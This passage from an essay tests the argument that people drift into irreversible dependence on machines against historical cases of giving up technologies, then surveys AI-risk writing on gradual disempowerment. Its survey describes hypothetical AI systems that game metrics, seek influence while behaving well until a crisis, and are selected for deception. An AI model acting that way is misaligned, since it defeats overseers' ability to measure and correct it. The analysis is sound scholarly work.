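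Kaczynski became part of the debate about AI because of a passage near the end of the essay. He supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He expects people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running may be too complex for people to make, and turning off the machines "would amount to suicide". If people do keep control, he says, a tiny elite will run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work.

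This argument is better than the one about compromise because it doesn't require technology to be a single system or laws to decay, and its conclusion is only that people *might* drift into this position. It combines Butler's point about tempting steps with Wiener's problem of supervision, except that people fall behind because the decisions are complex, not because the machines are fast. He doesn't explain why people who hand over the calculations would also stop choosing their goals, or why they would keep no simpler system in reserve.

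The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named its author only on the next page. Kurzweil agreed that industrialisation had done real damage, but he thought that going back was neither attractive nor possible, because there were too many people and too little nature left. He expected people to merge with their machines during the twenty-first century, an idea close to the reply in *Erewhon* that machines are limbs.

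Kurzweil's answer counters the call to dismantle industry but not the warning about dependence. By saying that people are stuck with technology, he agrees that it has become too hard to give up. Butler had taken the same fact as proof of servitude in 1863, while Kurzweil took it as a reason to go on. Neither inference is sound, because something people can't give up may be good or bad for them.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kaczynski's passage in an advance copy of Kurzweil's book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000, Joy called the bomber's acts murderous but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

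Most of Joy's essay is about a different danger, that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might be able to copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could spread without limit. Small groups could do the damage, since they would need knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research altogether. He was encouraged by the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and he wanted scientists to swear something like a doctor's oath.

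Joy borrowed Kaczynski's warning but rejected his theory that partial limits on technology could never last, since he proposed relinquishing only some research. His proposal suits the danger of self-copying machines fairly well, because people can identify the research and forbid it. It would do little about gradual dependence, which can grow out of payroll programs and navigation apps that no treaty would cover.

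John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy the same year in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They said he had imagined technology advancing while society stood still. In their view, the two change together, each speeding up or holding back the other. They pointed out that Thomas Malthus had predicted famine two hundred years earlier and that H. G. Wells had later expected technology to crush society. Both warnings failed as forecasts, partly because people heard them and acted. Brown and Duguid also mentioned genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until public opposition slowed it.

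This is a good reply to determinism, and it means that warnings like Joy's are needed, but it is a weaker reply to the argument about dependence. The famine Malthus predicted didn't come, largely because farming became far more productive, and a much larger population now relies on fertiliser factories and tractors. Society did respond to the danger, but in a way that made machines harder to give up, much as steam did in Butler's treatise. The response to modified food was different, because European shoppers could still buy ordinary food and lost very little by refusing the modified kind.

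## Cases in which people refused or gave up a technology

European shoppers had never come to depend on genetically modified food. Kaczynski addressed the harder case, in which people already depend on an innovation. He claimed that they give it up only for a more advanced one. Historical cases can be used to test both this claim and the premise that no stopping point is stable, but they differ in three important ways: whether people refused the technology early or gave it up after years of dependence, whether they had a substitute, and whether they could act alone or needed their rivals to do the same.

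### The Amish

More than 300,000 Amish, members of a Christian group known for travelling by horse and buggy, lived in North America in 2015. They use some modern machines, though outsiders often suppose they reject them all. *You hold the whole world in your hand* (Nolt, 2015) begins with an Amish man who holds patents and runs a workshop full of up-to-date machine tools, but won't have a mobile phone.

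An Amish church district, a congregation of roughly sixteen to twenty households, usually decides for itself whether to allow a machine. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules that covers technology among other things. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can speed up or delay a change but can't decide for them, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it.

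Amish church districts settle many details of their rules between formal reviews. A district may forbid telephones in the house without saying how far away a shared telephone must be. One member may then put one at the end of the lane, and another may put one in the workshop next door. After some months or years, the district either accepts the practice or tells members to scale it back. Members promise at baptism to obey the *Ordnung*, the church's rules, according to Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, and they risk excommunication if they break that promise.

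The Amish make slippery-slope arguments of their own. One of their publications says that using a car is "hardly wrong in itself" but that using it freely will lead families to go off in separate directions. This is Schauer's form of the argument, in which a harmless first step leads to a feared later one. They object to mains electricity for a similar reason, because a house with a socket in every room is ready for any device. So they choose the device first and then find a way to power it, such as a battery for a clock or propane for a refrigerator.

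People have also given up technologies they had already adopted. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and collectively disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines had caused a series of quarrels. They had owned the telephones for only a few years, and they replaced them with shared telephone booths at the ends of their lanes.

Mobile phones were harder for the Amish to refuse. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no landlines yet, and one man told Nolt that they became "okay 2.0" because landlines were already acceptable. This is a clear example of Volokh's account of how people extend an existing rule. Later phones came with cameras and internet access, which the Amish had long forbidden. By 2015, some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had got their members to replace mobile phones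 with a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to the cellular network. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar device, deliberately bulky, that builders plug into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts, and everybody nearby can hear the call.

The Amish have continued to grow in number despite these restrictions. Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) counts 1,916 districts in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, a third more than nine years earlier. Large families explain much of the growth, but it also depended on children staying when they could have left.

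A defender of the slippery-slope argument could reply that the Amish are also becoming dependent on machines, but slowly. Some evidence supports this. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it, and Nolt reports that businesspeople pressed for phones during the recession around 2009, when they had to compete harder for customers. But in some places, communities responded to the pressure by adopting a clumsier phone instead of dropping their restrictions, which is more resistance than Butler's professor would have expected.

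Other groups may not be able to limit their use of technology as the Amish do. The Amish can do so partly because the people around them don't. They hire drivers, sell to customers who have computers, and live in a country whose army and hospitals use modern machines. They also decide only for themselves, whereas the Luddites tried to stop machines that other people owned.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

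Writers on technology usually cite Japan as the example of a whole country giving up a technology. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese adopted firearms enthusiastically after 1543, made them as well as anyone in Europe, and then abandoned them for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), the main reason Perrin gave was that the samurai hated to see quickly trained peasants with guns threaten men who had spent their lives mastering the sword.

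Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have argued against Perrin's claim that Japan gave up guns, which would be an excellent counterexample if it were true. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their case. The government's sword hunt of 1588 was mainly about who could carry swords in public, and villagers went on owning guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number was rising at the time when, in Perrin's account, the Japanese were giving them up. In Matsumoto in 1687, the peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

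Perrin was right that gun use had changed. After the wars ended, gunsmiths lost much of their trade and people rarely shot one another. Villagers used their guns on boar and deer, and even in uprisings they fired them mostly as signals. The lords, in turn, generally didn't fire on the villagers. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement, backed by severe punishments and by village checks on who could be trusted with a gun. In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026) similarly finds plenty of firearms, which had become farm tools for some people and marks of rank for others.

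Japan kept the gun but largely gave up one use of it for about two centuries. Ellul thought such a stopping point impossible, since he held that a technique has only one real use. Japan's restraint lasted while the country had no serious wars and little contact with foreign powers, and its armies rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Japan disarmed its civilians only after 1945, on the orders of an occupying army.

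### CFCs and leaded petrol

The clearest cases of people giving up a technology they deeply depended on are leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Both came from the work of the American engineer Thomas Midgley, who found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. By the end of the decade he had also helped to develop CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. By the 1970s most of the world's petrol contained lead, and CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

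In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. No country could fix this alone, and a manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost its customers to the others. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poor ones. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

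Many uses of CFCs had no ready substitute when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often credit the treaty's success to substitutes being available. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, once it looked likely. The prospect of having to give up CFCs helped to produce the substitutes. This is evidence against treating the lack of a substitute as a fixed fact about a technology.

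Leaded petrol mostly poisoned children in the country that burned it, so each government could act alone, but the phase-out took decades. The United States began cutting lead in the 1970s and banned it in petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Refiners could make good petrol without lead for a small extra cost.

American cars also created a slippery slope away from leaded petrol. From 1975, most new models had catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so the cars' owners had to buy unleaded petrol. Every year more drivers needed it, more filling stations sold it, and fewer people had any reason to defend lead. Lock-in can make it hard for a society to return to a technology it has given up, as well as to give one up. The exception is light aircraft. Many of their engines were built for leaded fuel, and for decades no approved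 replacement suited all of them. American pilots were still buying leaded fuel half a century after the phase-out began, and the government's target for ending it is 2030.

The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded gasoline refute the claim that people never give up a technology they depend on, but both fit Kaczynski's exception for technologies that are replaced by better ones. Neither reduced people's wider dependence on machines, since they kept their refrigerators and drove more than ever.

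### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany gave up nuclear power without a better replacement ready. Its reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed on a gradual exit in 2000, but a conservative government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight reactors that year, three more at the end of 2021, and the last three in April 2023.

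*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power plants to estimate the cost of the closures after Fukushima. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier working paper by Jarvis and colleagues had put it at about $12 billion. Even the published range is uncertain, but it is one of the few real measurements of the cost of giving up a technology. It comes to roughly €35 to €95 a year for each person in Germany. A rich country can bear that, though the average doesn't show that some people died. The study concludes that the phase-out cost more than it was worth, and that policymakers could think otherwise only if they greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

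Whether Germany was wise to give up nuclear power doesn't matter for Kaczynski's claim. Germans did without a technology they had relied on, and coal, an older technology, largely took its place at first. His exception for technologies replaced by more advanced ones doesn't cover that.

Germany's exit from nuclear power has also become hard to reverse. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who regrets the exit, said in March 2026 that "The decision is irreversible" (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree*, 2026). Some former managers of the plants disagree, and wrote to him in June that the recently closed reactors could run again if the dismantling stopped (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). According to a report they relied on, which was written with a pro-nuclear group, up to 14 reactors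 could return.

Merz's obstacle seems to be mostly political. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that he would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which he refuses to work. But each month of dismantling also makes a return technically harder, and the people who know how to run the plants are getting older. A country can gradually lose the ability to use a technology, much as Winner thought people drift into using one.

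### Keeping a fallback

Some institutions have tried to stay able to work without a technology while continuing to use it. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was much easier and more accurate. In 2015 it brought back a few hours of teaching, largely because it feared that an enemy might jam the satellite signals or attack the computers.

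In the Navy's case, rivalry discouraged dependence, whereas Butler's professor had expected rivalry to increase it. An opponent who can switch off a machine gives its user a reason to manage without it. The Navy also acted while it still had people who could teach celestial navigation. But a few hours in a classroom don't make someone a navigator, and a sextant fixes a position only to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to bring a ship home but not to guide a missile. Similarly, a driver who puts a road atlas back in her car is better off, provided she sometimes uses it.

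Cash is harder to preserve, because it is useless unless other people accept it. In Sweden, the share of people who had paid in cash for their latest purchase fell from about 40 per cent in 2010 to about 10 per cent a decade later. Since 2021, a Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide cash services, but it doesn't require shops to accept cash, so people may struggle to spend the notes they withdraw. In Norway, shops that serve consumers from staffed premises have generally had to accept cash for purchases up to 20,000 kroner since October 2024, although people were using it for only about 3 per cent of payments in shops.

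Both governments were thinking of power cuts, cyberattacks and people who can't use a banking app. Like the duty to maintain road signs, their laws protect a stopping point that people would otherwise wear away by each doing what is convenient. A few years is too short a time to show whether it will last. If hardly anyone uses cash, tills will run out of change and staff will forget how to count it, whatever the law requires.

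### Collections made for the AI debate

Some researchers have gone looking for such cases in order to learn whether people could hold back AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would fall on others, or other ethical concerns. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. AI Impacts gives rough estimates of what people went without:

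| Technology resisted | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

Two of the three technologies were refused before anyone depended on them, so they provide little evidence about whether people can give up a technology they already rely on. The large sums in the table also greatly overstate the temptation to accept these technologies, because they are mostly gains to the world at large rather than to whoever makes the decision. An ethics board that turns down a vaccine trial doesn't lose a trillion dollars itself, and it avoids the blame if a volunteer dies, while few people will blame it for a delay.

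The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists far more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nuclear-powered aircraft never entered service. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they rarely remember weapons nobody built, and because they assume afterwards that those weapons would never have worked.

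Maas is probably right about memory, but some cases should come off his list. It includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which repeats Perrin's account. It attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, though heavy batteries and short range would explain much of it. Maas has said that many of his roughly 160 candidate cases need further analysis. Most of the cases left would still be inventions that never came into wide use.

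The usual objection is that people stood to gain less from these technologies than from AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, while the gains from nuclear power are much harder to achieve. Maas concedes much of this, saying that restraint was easier when projects were slow, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way, and that these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

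The objection is strong, but the size of the gain matters less than who gets it and how soon. Geoengineering might be worth trillions without giving anyone in particular a strong reason to pursue it. AI quickly makes money for both the firms that sell it and the firms that use it. Of the cases here, CFCs come closest to AI, because they were profitable from the start and thousands of firms relied on them. But they were a single group of chemicals made by a fairly small number of companies, and customers didn't care which gas kept their food cold.

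### Which form of the premise survives

| What people gave up | How long they had used it | What they used instead | Did rivals have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish home telephones | A few years | Shared booths | No |
| Amish mobile phones, in some districts | Up to about 20 years | Bulkier phones without internet | No |
| CFCs | Over 50 years | New chemicals and processes | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Over 50 years | Unleaded petrol | No |
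| German nuclear power | About 60 years | Coal, imports and other sources | No |

The cases in the table refute the claim that people never reverse their dependence on a technology. Every row is consistent with a weaker claim, that people rarely do so without a substitute. But somebody noticed these cases because people succeeded in leaving, so the table can't show how rare success is.

To test the weaker claim, a researcher would have to list the technologies that people depended on at some past date, without first checking which ones they later gave up. The next step would be to record which of these did serious harm, which had a substitute, and how often people gave them up. The researcher would also have to define "substitute" in advance. If coal counts as a substitute for nuclear power despite the deaths it causes, then walking might count as one for the car, and the claim becomes true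 of almost everything. If a substitute must be equally good, Germany's exit from nuclear power is an exception.

Of the cases in the table, only the CFC phase-out required rivals to agree, and competition between rivals was the point that mattered most to Butler's professor. The treaty penalized countries that stayed out and paid those that couldn't afford to join. One success under those conditions shows that competition can be overcome, but it gives little idea of how often it will be, particularly where nobody has started work on a substitute.

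## How writers on AI risk have adopted or rejected the argument

Writers on AI risk have found competition between rivals the most useful part of Butler's argument, and hardly any of them worry about machines that eat and reproduce. Many expect firms and governments to hand decisions to AI because their rivals are doing it. For a long time this was a minority view, and the more familiar story was about a single, very capable system that escapes its makers' control and takes over quickly.

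### Slow versions of the danger, 2002 to 2023

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described both a sudden and a slow catastrophe. In the sudden version, people give the first superintelligence a mistaken goal and it destroys them. In the slow version, which he called a whimper, competition shapes an advanced civilisation until it contains almost nothing that people value, because those who spend time on such things expand more slowly than their rivals. Bostrom thought this process might be impossible to halt once it began, so the only practical defence might be to prevent it from starting. This is the strict form of the slippery-slope argument, in which there is no stopping point after the first step. But one of his examples was a race to colonise space, which nobody was yet able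 to start in 2002.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, placed the slow version much closer to the present. In the forum post "What failure looks like" (2019), he expected trouble from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A city may want less crime, but it can only train a system to reduce reported crime, which the system could also do by discouraging victims from reporting. The two goals roughly coincide while systems are weak, but better systems find more unwanted ways to improve the figures. By then people are richer on paper and unsure whether anything is wrong. He wrote that a catastrophe probably wouldn't resemble a surprise coup by a malicious machine.

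Christiano also described a scenario in which AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Society comes to rely on them. A war or a large cyberattack then makes many of them fail at once, and people can no longer run things without them.

The part of Christiano's argument about measurement needs weaker assumptions, but people can correct a bad measure. British statisticians, for example, have interviewed households about crime since 1982 because many victims never go to the police. Christiano could answer that a capable enough system would learn to influence the interviews too, so the correction works only if somebody keeps a measure that the system can't influence.

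In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried more about lost skills. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on what they know, because until now a civilisation could survive only by teaching the next generation. Once machines can hold the knowledge and use it, young people have much less reason to spend twenty years acquiring it, and eventually nobody could take the work back. Russell knew of no technical remedy and hoped for a change in culture. The loss isn't automatic, since plenty of people still learn chess for fun long after computers beat the world champion, but it's hard to imagine enough people learning sewage treatment for the same reason.

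Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described automated production that nobody steers in "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021). His main story runs roughly as follows:

1. Software companies sell managers an assistant that recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
3. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they trade more and more with one another.
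4. Boards and governments can't tell what these companies are really doing, but output is rising.
5. People realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then they get too many necessities from the same companies to shut them down.
6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

No single company could prevent this. If one board switches off its software, a competitor takes its customers and the process continues, as it would have without Butler's mill owner. Christiano objected in the comments that the story seemed to require AI systems that didn't do what their owners wanted, since a system that did would presumably warn its owner about the oxygen in time. Critch thought such systems wouldn't be enough, because their owners would still have to compete.

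Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came closest to Butler's 1863 letter. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he argued that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and that AI systems will have all three. Firms copy the systems that bring them money and influence and drop the others. Hendrycks expected this to favour selfish and deceptive systems. The mechanism is real, but dogs mostly became friendlier under similar selection, because breeders could see which puppies bit. Selection will favour deceptive systems where buyers can't detect the deception or where someone else suffers from it.

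Russell retells the war over machines in *Erewhon*. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists Butler's 1863 letter alongside Turing, Wiener and Good as a forerunner of today's fears. She credits him with the conclusion that machines might dominate humanity. Christiano and Critch don't mention him, but they are much closer to his reasoning about competition and dependence. People trained in computer science arrived at that reasoning on their own, which counts in its favour, but only slightly, because they were also reading each other.

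### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues stated the slow version most fully, and gave it its usual name, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state by small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. It requires only that AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most of what institutions now need people for, not that they plot anything. Kulveit and colleagues listed work, decisions, art and even companionship as examples in the version for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, which they gave a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

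Their argument depends on distinguishing the influence people exert on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have without trying, because institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed partly because soldiers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. Those soldiers had no vote on the attack but could refuse to carry it out, whereas an automated unit might have gone ahead.

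Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because they have never had to live without it. The table lists their six claims beside the closest points in Butler.

| Claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nearest point in Butler | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to | The hope of kind masters | The possible masters are institutions that already exist |
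| They serve people partly because people steer them and partly because they need people | Machines will treat people well while people are profitable to them | States and cultures need people too |
| As they need people less, both kinds of influence shrink | Machines depend on people until they can reproduce without them | The need shrinks one task at a time |
| AI will pursue incentives that are already bad for people more effectively than people do | None | The harm grows out of faults that institutions already have |
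| Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse | Competition and population both tie people to steam | A remedy in one system can fail because of the other two |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive | People are gradually superseded | A reason to expect the end to be bad |

The largest change is that Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions will stop needing people, whereas Butler's professor feared people would come to need machines. The driver with her navigation app already depends on a machine, but her employer still can't deliver anything without her. If he buys self-driving vans, she may no longer need the app, but she will have lost her only leverage over him, which was his need for her work.

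The two dangers call for different precautions. Road atlases, celestial navigation and cash protect people against a machine that fails or that they want to give up, but they don't help someone whose work is no longer needed. Detecting disempowerment would require measures such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax revenue that comes from workers, since how well people cope without their software would be a poor guide.

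The new version also includes the reply that Butler's professor failed to give the contented party: their comfort would last only while somebody had a reason to provide it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, they would find it hard to protect themselves through government, because the economy, culture and state affect one another. Suppose a country taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. The state then gets most of its money from a few companies and little from wages, so it has more reason to please the companies. They can spend part of their profits on lobbying for a lower tax. Voters learn about the dispute through assistants that the same companies run, and many voters have grown fond of those assistants. If the companies win, they have more money to spend on the next dispute.

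In a February 2025 post, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", Kulveit complained that people who discuss the economy tend to assume the state will fix it, while people who discuss the state assume something else will keep it in order, so the problem is always left to another part of society. The complaint is fair against anyone who takes such a rescue for granted, but it doesn't prove that no rescue will come. Governments have sometimes controlled companies they depended on for revenue, as when they broke up Standard Oil and taxed tobacco heavily.

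Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own or do, and tax the profits. But such limits would be expensive and make those who adopt them less competitive, and the pressure to relax them would grow as AI improved, so they would serve mostly as stopgaps. This is a milder form of the premise that no stopping point is stable. Kulveit and colleagues put more hope in learning how to keep whole institutions working for people, but they admit that nobody has a concrete plan for doing so. That makes stopgaps more valuable, because limits can prompt people to look for a lasting solution, as the prospect of a limit on CFCs prompted work on substitutes.

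The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people's deliberate influence over institutions fades once the institutions no longer need them. *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes a similar danger and is named after the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil to neglect their citizens. Norway found oil and stayed democratic, probably because it was already a democracy, but it is only a mild test of the claim because Norwegians still pay high taxes and do most of the country's work. Pensioners are a harder test because no economy needs them very much, yet they do well out of elections in most rich countries. However, they vote alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves, and there is no example of a country where hardly anybody works.

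### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it permanently collapses from a shock it could once have survived. She compares this process to a frog in slowly heated water.

Her example is set in 2035 and is called "perfect storm MISTER", short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Fake videos become almost impossible to tell from real ones. Criminals take over networked refrigerators and mirrors and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, people censor themselves, and trust in the news and public institutions collapses. Trading programs make markets more volatile. A cyberattack on power grids across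 three continents then sets off the final crisis.

Kasirzadeh's scenario differs in structure from gradual disempowerment, though people often group the two. In the slippery-slope argument, each step is attractive to the people who take it. Most of the steps in her scenario are harms from the start, and people would oppose a botnet of refrigerators without being warned about later steps. Her argument is closer to one about cumulative damage, in which each harm leaves society less able to absorb the next. The difficulty of giving up machines matters mainly in the background to her scenario, where people have already put networked devices into many products because they were convenient.

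Fraud and blackouts are easier to resist than gradual dependence because people can see them and have reason to demand action at every stage, whereas a cheaper or better service rarely provokes a protest. But a society that repairs each kind of damage adequately may still be fragile if the repairs depend on one another. For example, a bank can restore its accounts after an attack only if it has electricity. Kasirzadeh explains how such harms could combine, but her scenario does not include an estimate of how much damage a society can take before it stops recovering.

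### Delegation with a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes gradual delegation in a failure-mode analysis, which traces how a harmful process could advance and which safeguards would have to fail. In the first of four stages, people transfer important authority to AI, and each transfer could be sensible on its own. Their influence then erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

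Some writers on AI risk deny that dependence must lead to disempowerment. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. So each move from one stage to the next needs its own evidence, and evidence of delegation isn't evidence of disempowerment. A company that lets software set its prices has delegated a decision, but it may still be far from disempowered.

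The analysis also shows why gradual loss deserves a separate place in any estimate of the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of a permanent disaster into two parts:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 10 per cent, and one in ten such catastrophes would do permanent damage. The first part of the total risk is then 1 per cent. If the chance of drifting into permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 3 per cent, the total is 4 per cent, and studying only catastrophes would miss three quarters of it. The paper gives no estimates of these probabilities, and they can't be derived from the formula.

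Sienicki and Sienicki's most useful point concerns Turing's idea of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power. They point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to do this but lose any workable alternative to the machine, so that it can't practically turn the machine off. People must be able to reverse the delegation in practice, which depends on independent backup systems, staff who still know the work, and rehearsals of the changeover. This is the same idea as exit cost. A hospital could test whether it can do without the machine by running a ward on the backup for a day, before an emergency.

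Their standard for permanence is harder to apply. They say, correctly, that failing to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. But an institution that waits for proof that recovery is impossible will get it too late. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and for practical purposes a steep rise in the difficulty of going back is a better warning sign.

### Whether people would resist

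In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and picture a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He considers both accounts close to technological determinism.

Jedlička draws on past revolts against machines, including the Luddites' breaking of looms and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines. He says the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, but he could have claimed more, since Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing Riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers who won rules on the use of AI in 2023. He adds that the workers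 now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than handloom weavers were.

His charge that the scenarios contain only self-reinforcing feedback is too strong. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh asks how people could tell that a system was nearing the point "where negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process". So she assumes that some negative feedback exists, though hardly anybody in her scenario for 2035 resists. Kulveit and colleagues start from the feedback that keeps institutions in line with human interests, and their whole argument is about how that feedback weakens.

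The studios gave way to the writers' strike because they couldn't yet make good television without writers. A strike is influence that people exert on purpose, but it works only when somebody needs their labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the same strike would achieve nothing once the studios could manage without writers. Jedlička is therefore most convincing about the early stages of dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues about the late ones. The outcome depends on whether people secure protections while others still need their labour, and Winner's point about drift suggests that many will organise too late.

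Jedlička's own account of lock-in also supports the argument he criticises. He expects workers, suppliers and investors who depend on AI for income to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that would defend it and treat further dependence as normal. People who had lost their jobs or their independence would form an opposing bloc and fight them. This is conflict, as he says, but one side can win and make the arrangement permanent. He concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades.

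Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, so he doubts that they would all reach the same end by the same route. *Gradual Disempowerment* does describe the loss as global. But these differences help only if the more cautious countries can hold out against the others. Erewhon was an exception in giving up machines, and Higgs went home from it with a plan to ship its people to Queensland. Jedlička gives no reason to think that cautious countries won't lose trade, talent or wars to the rest.

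Jedlička's own proposal is a "social singularity", a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. Fear of the machines could lead people to stop them, which would make the forecast self-defeating. He cites Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" among the accounts that imagine such a backlash, but he doesn't take up its argument about dependence. Brown and Duguid had made a similar point against Joy in 2000, though Jedlička is more cautious about the result. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that some societies escaped earlier traps doesn't show that ours will escape this one.

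### Whether slow change leaves time

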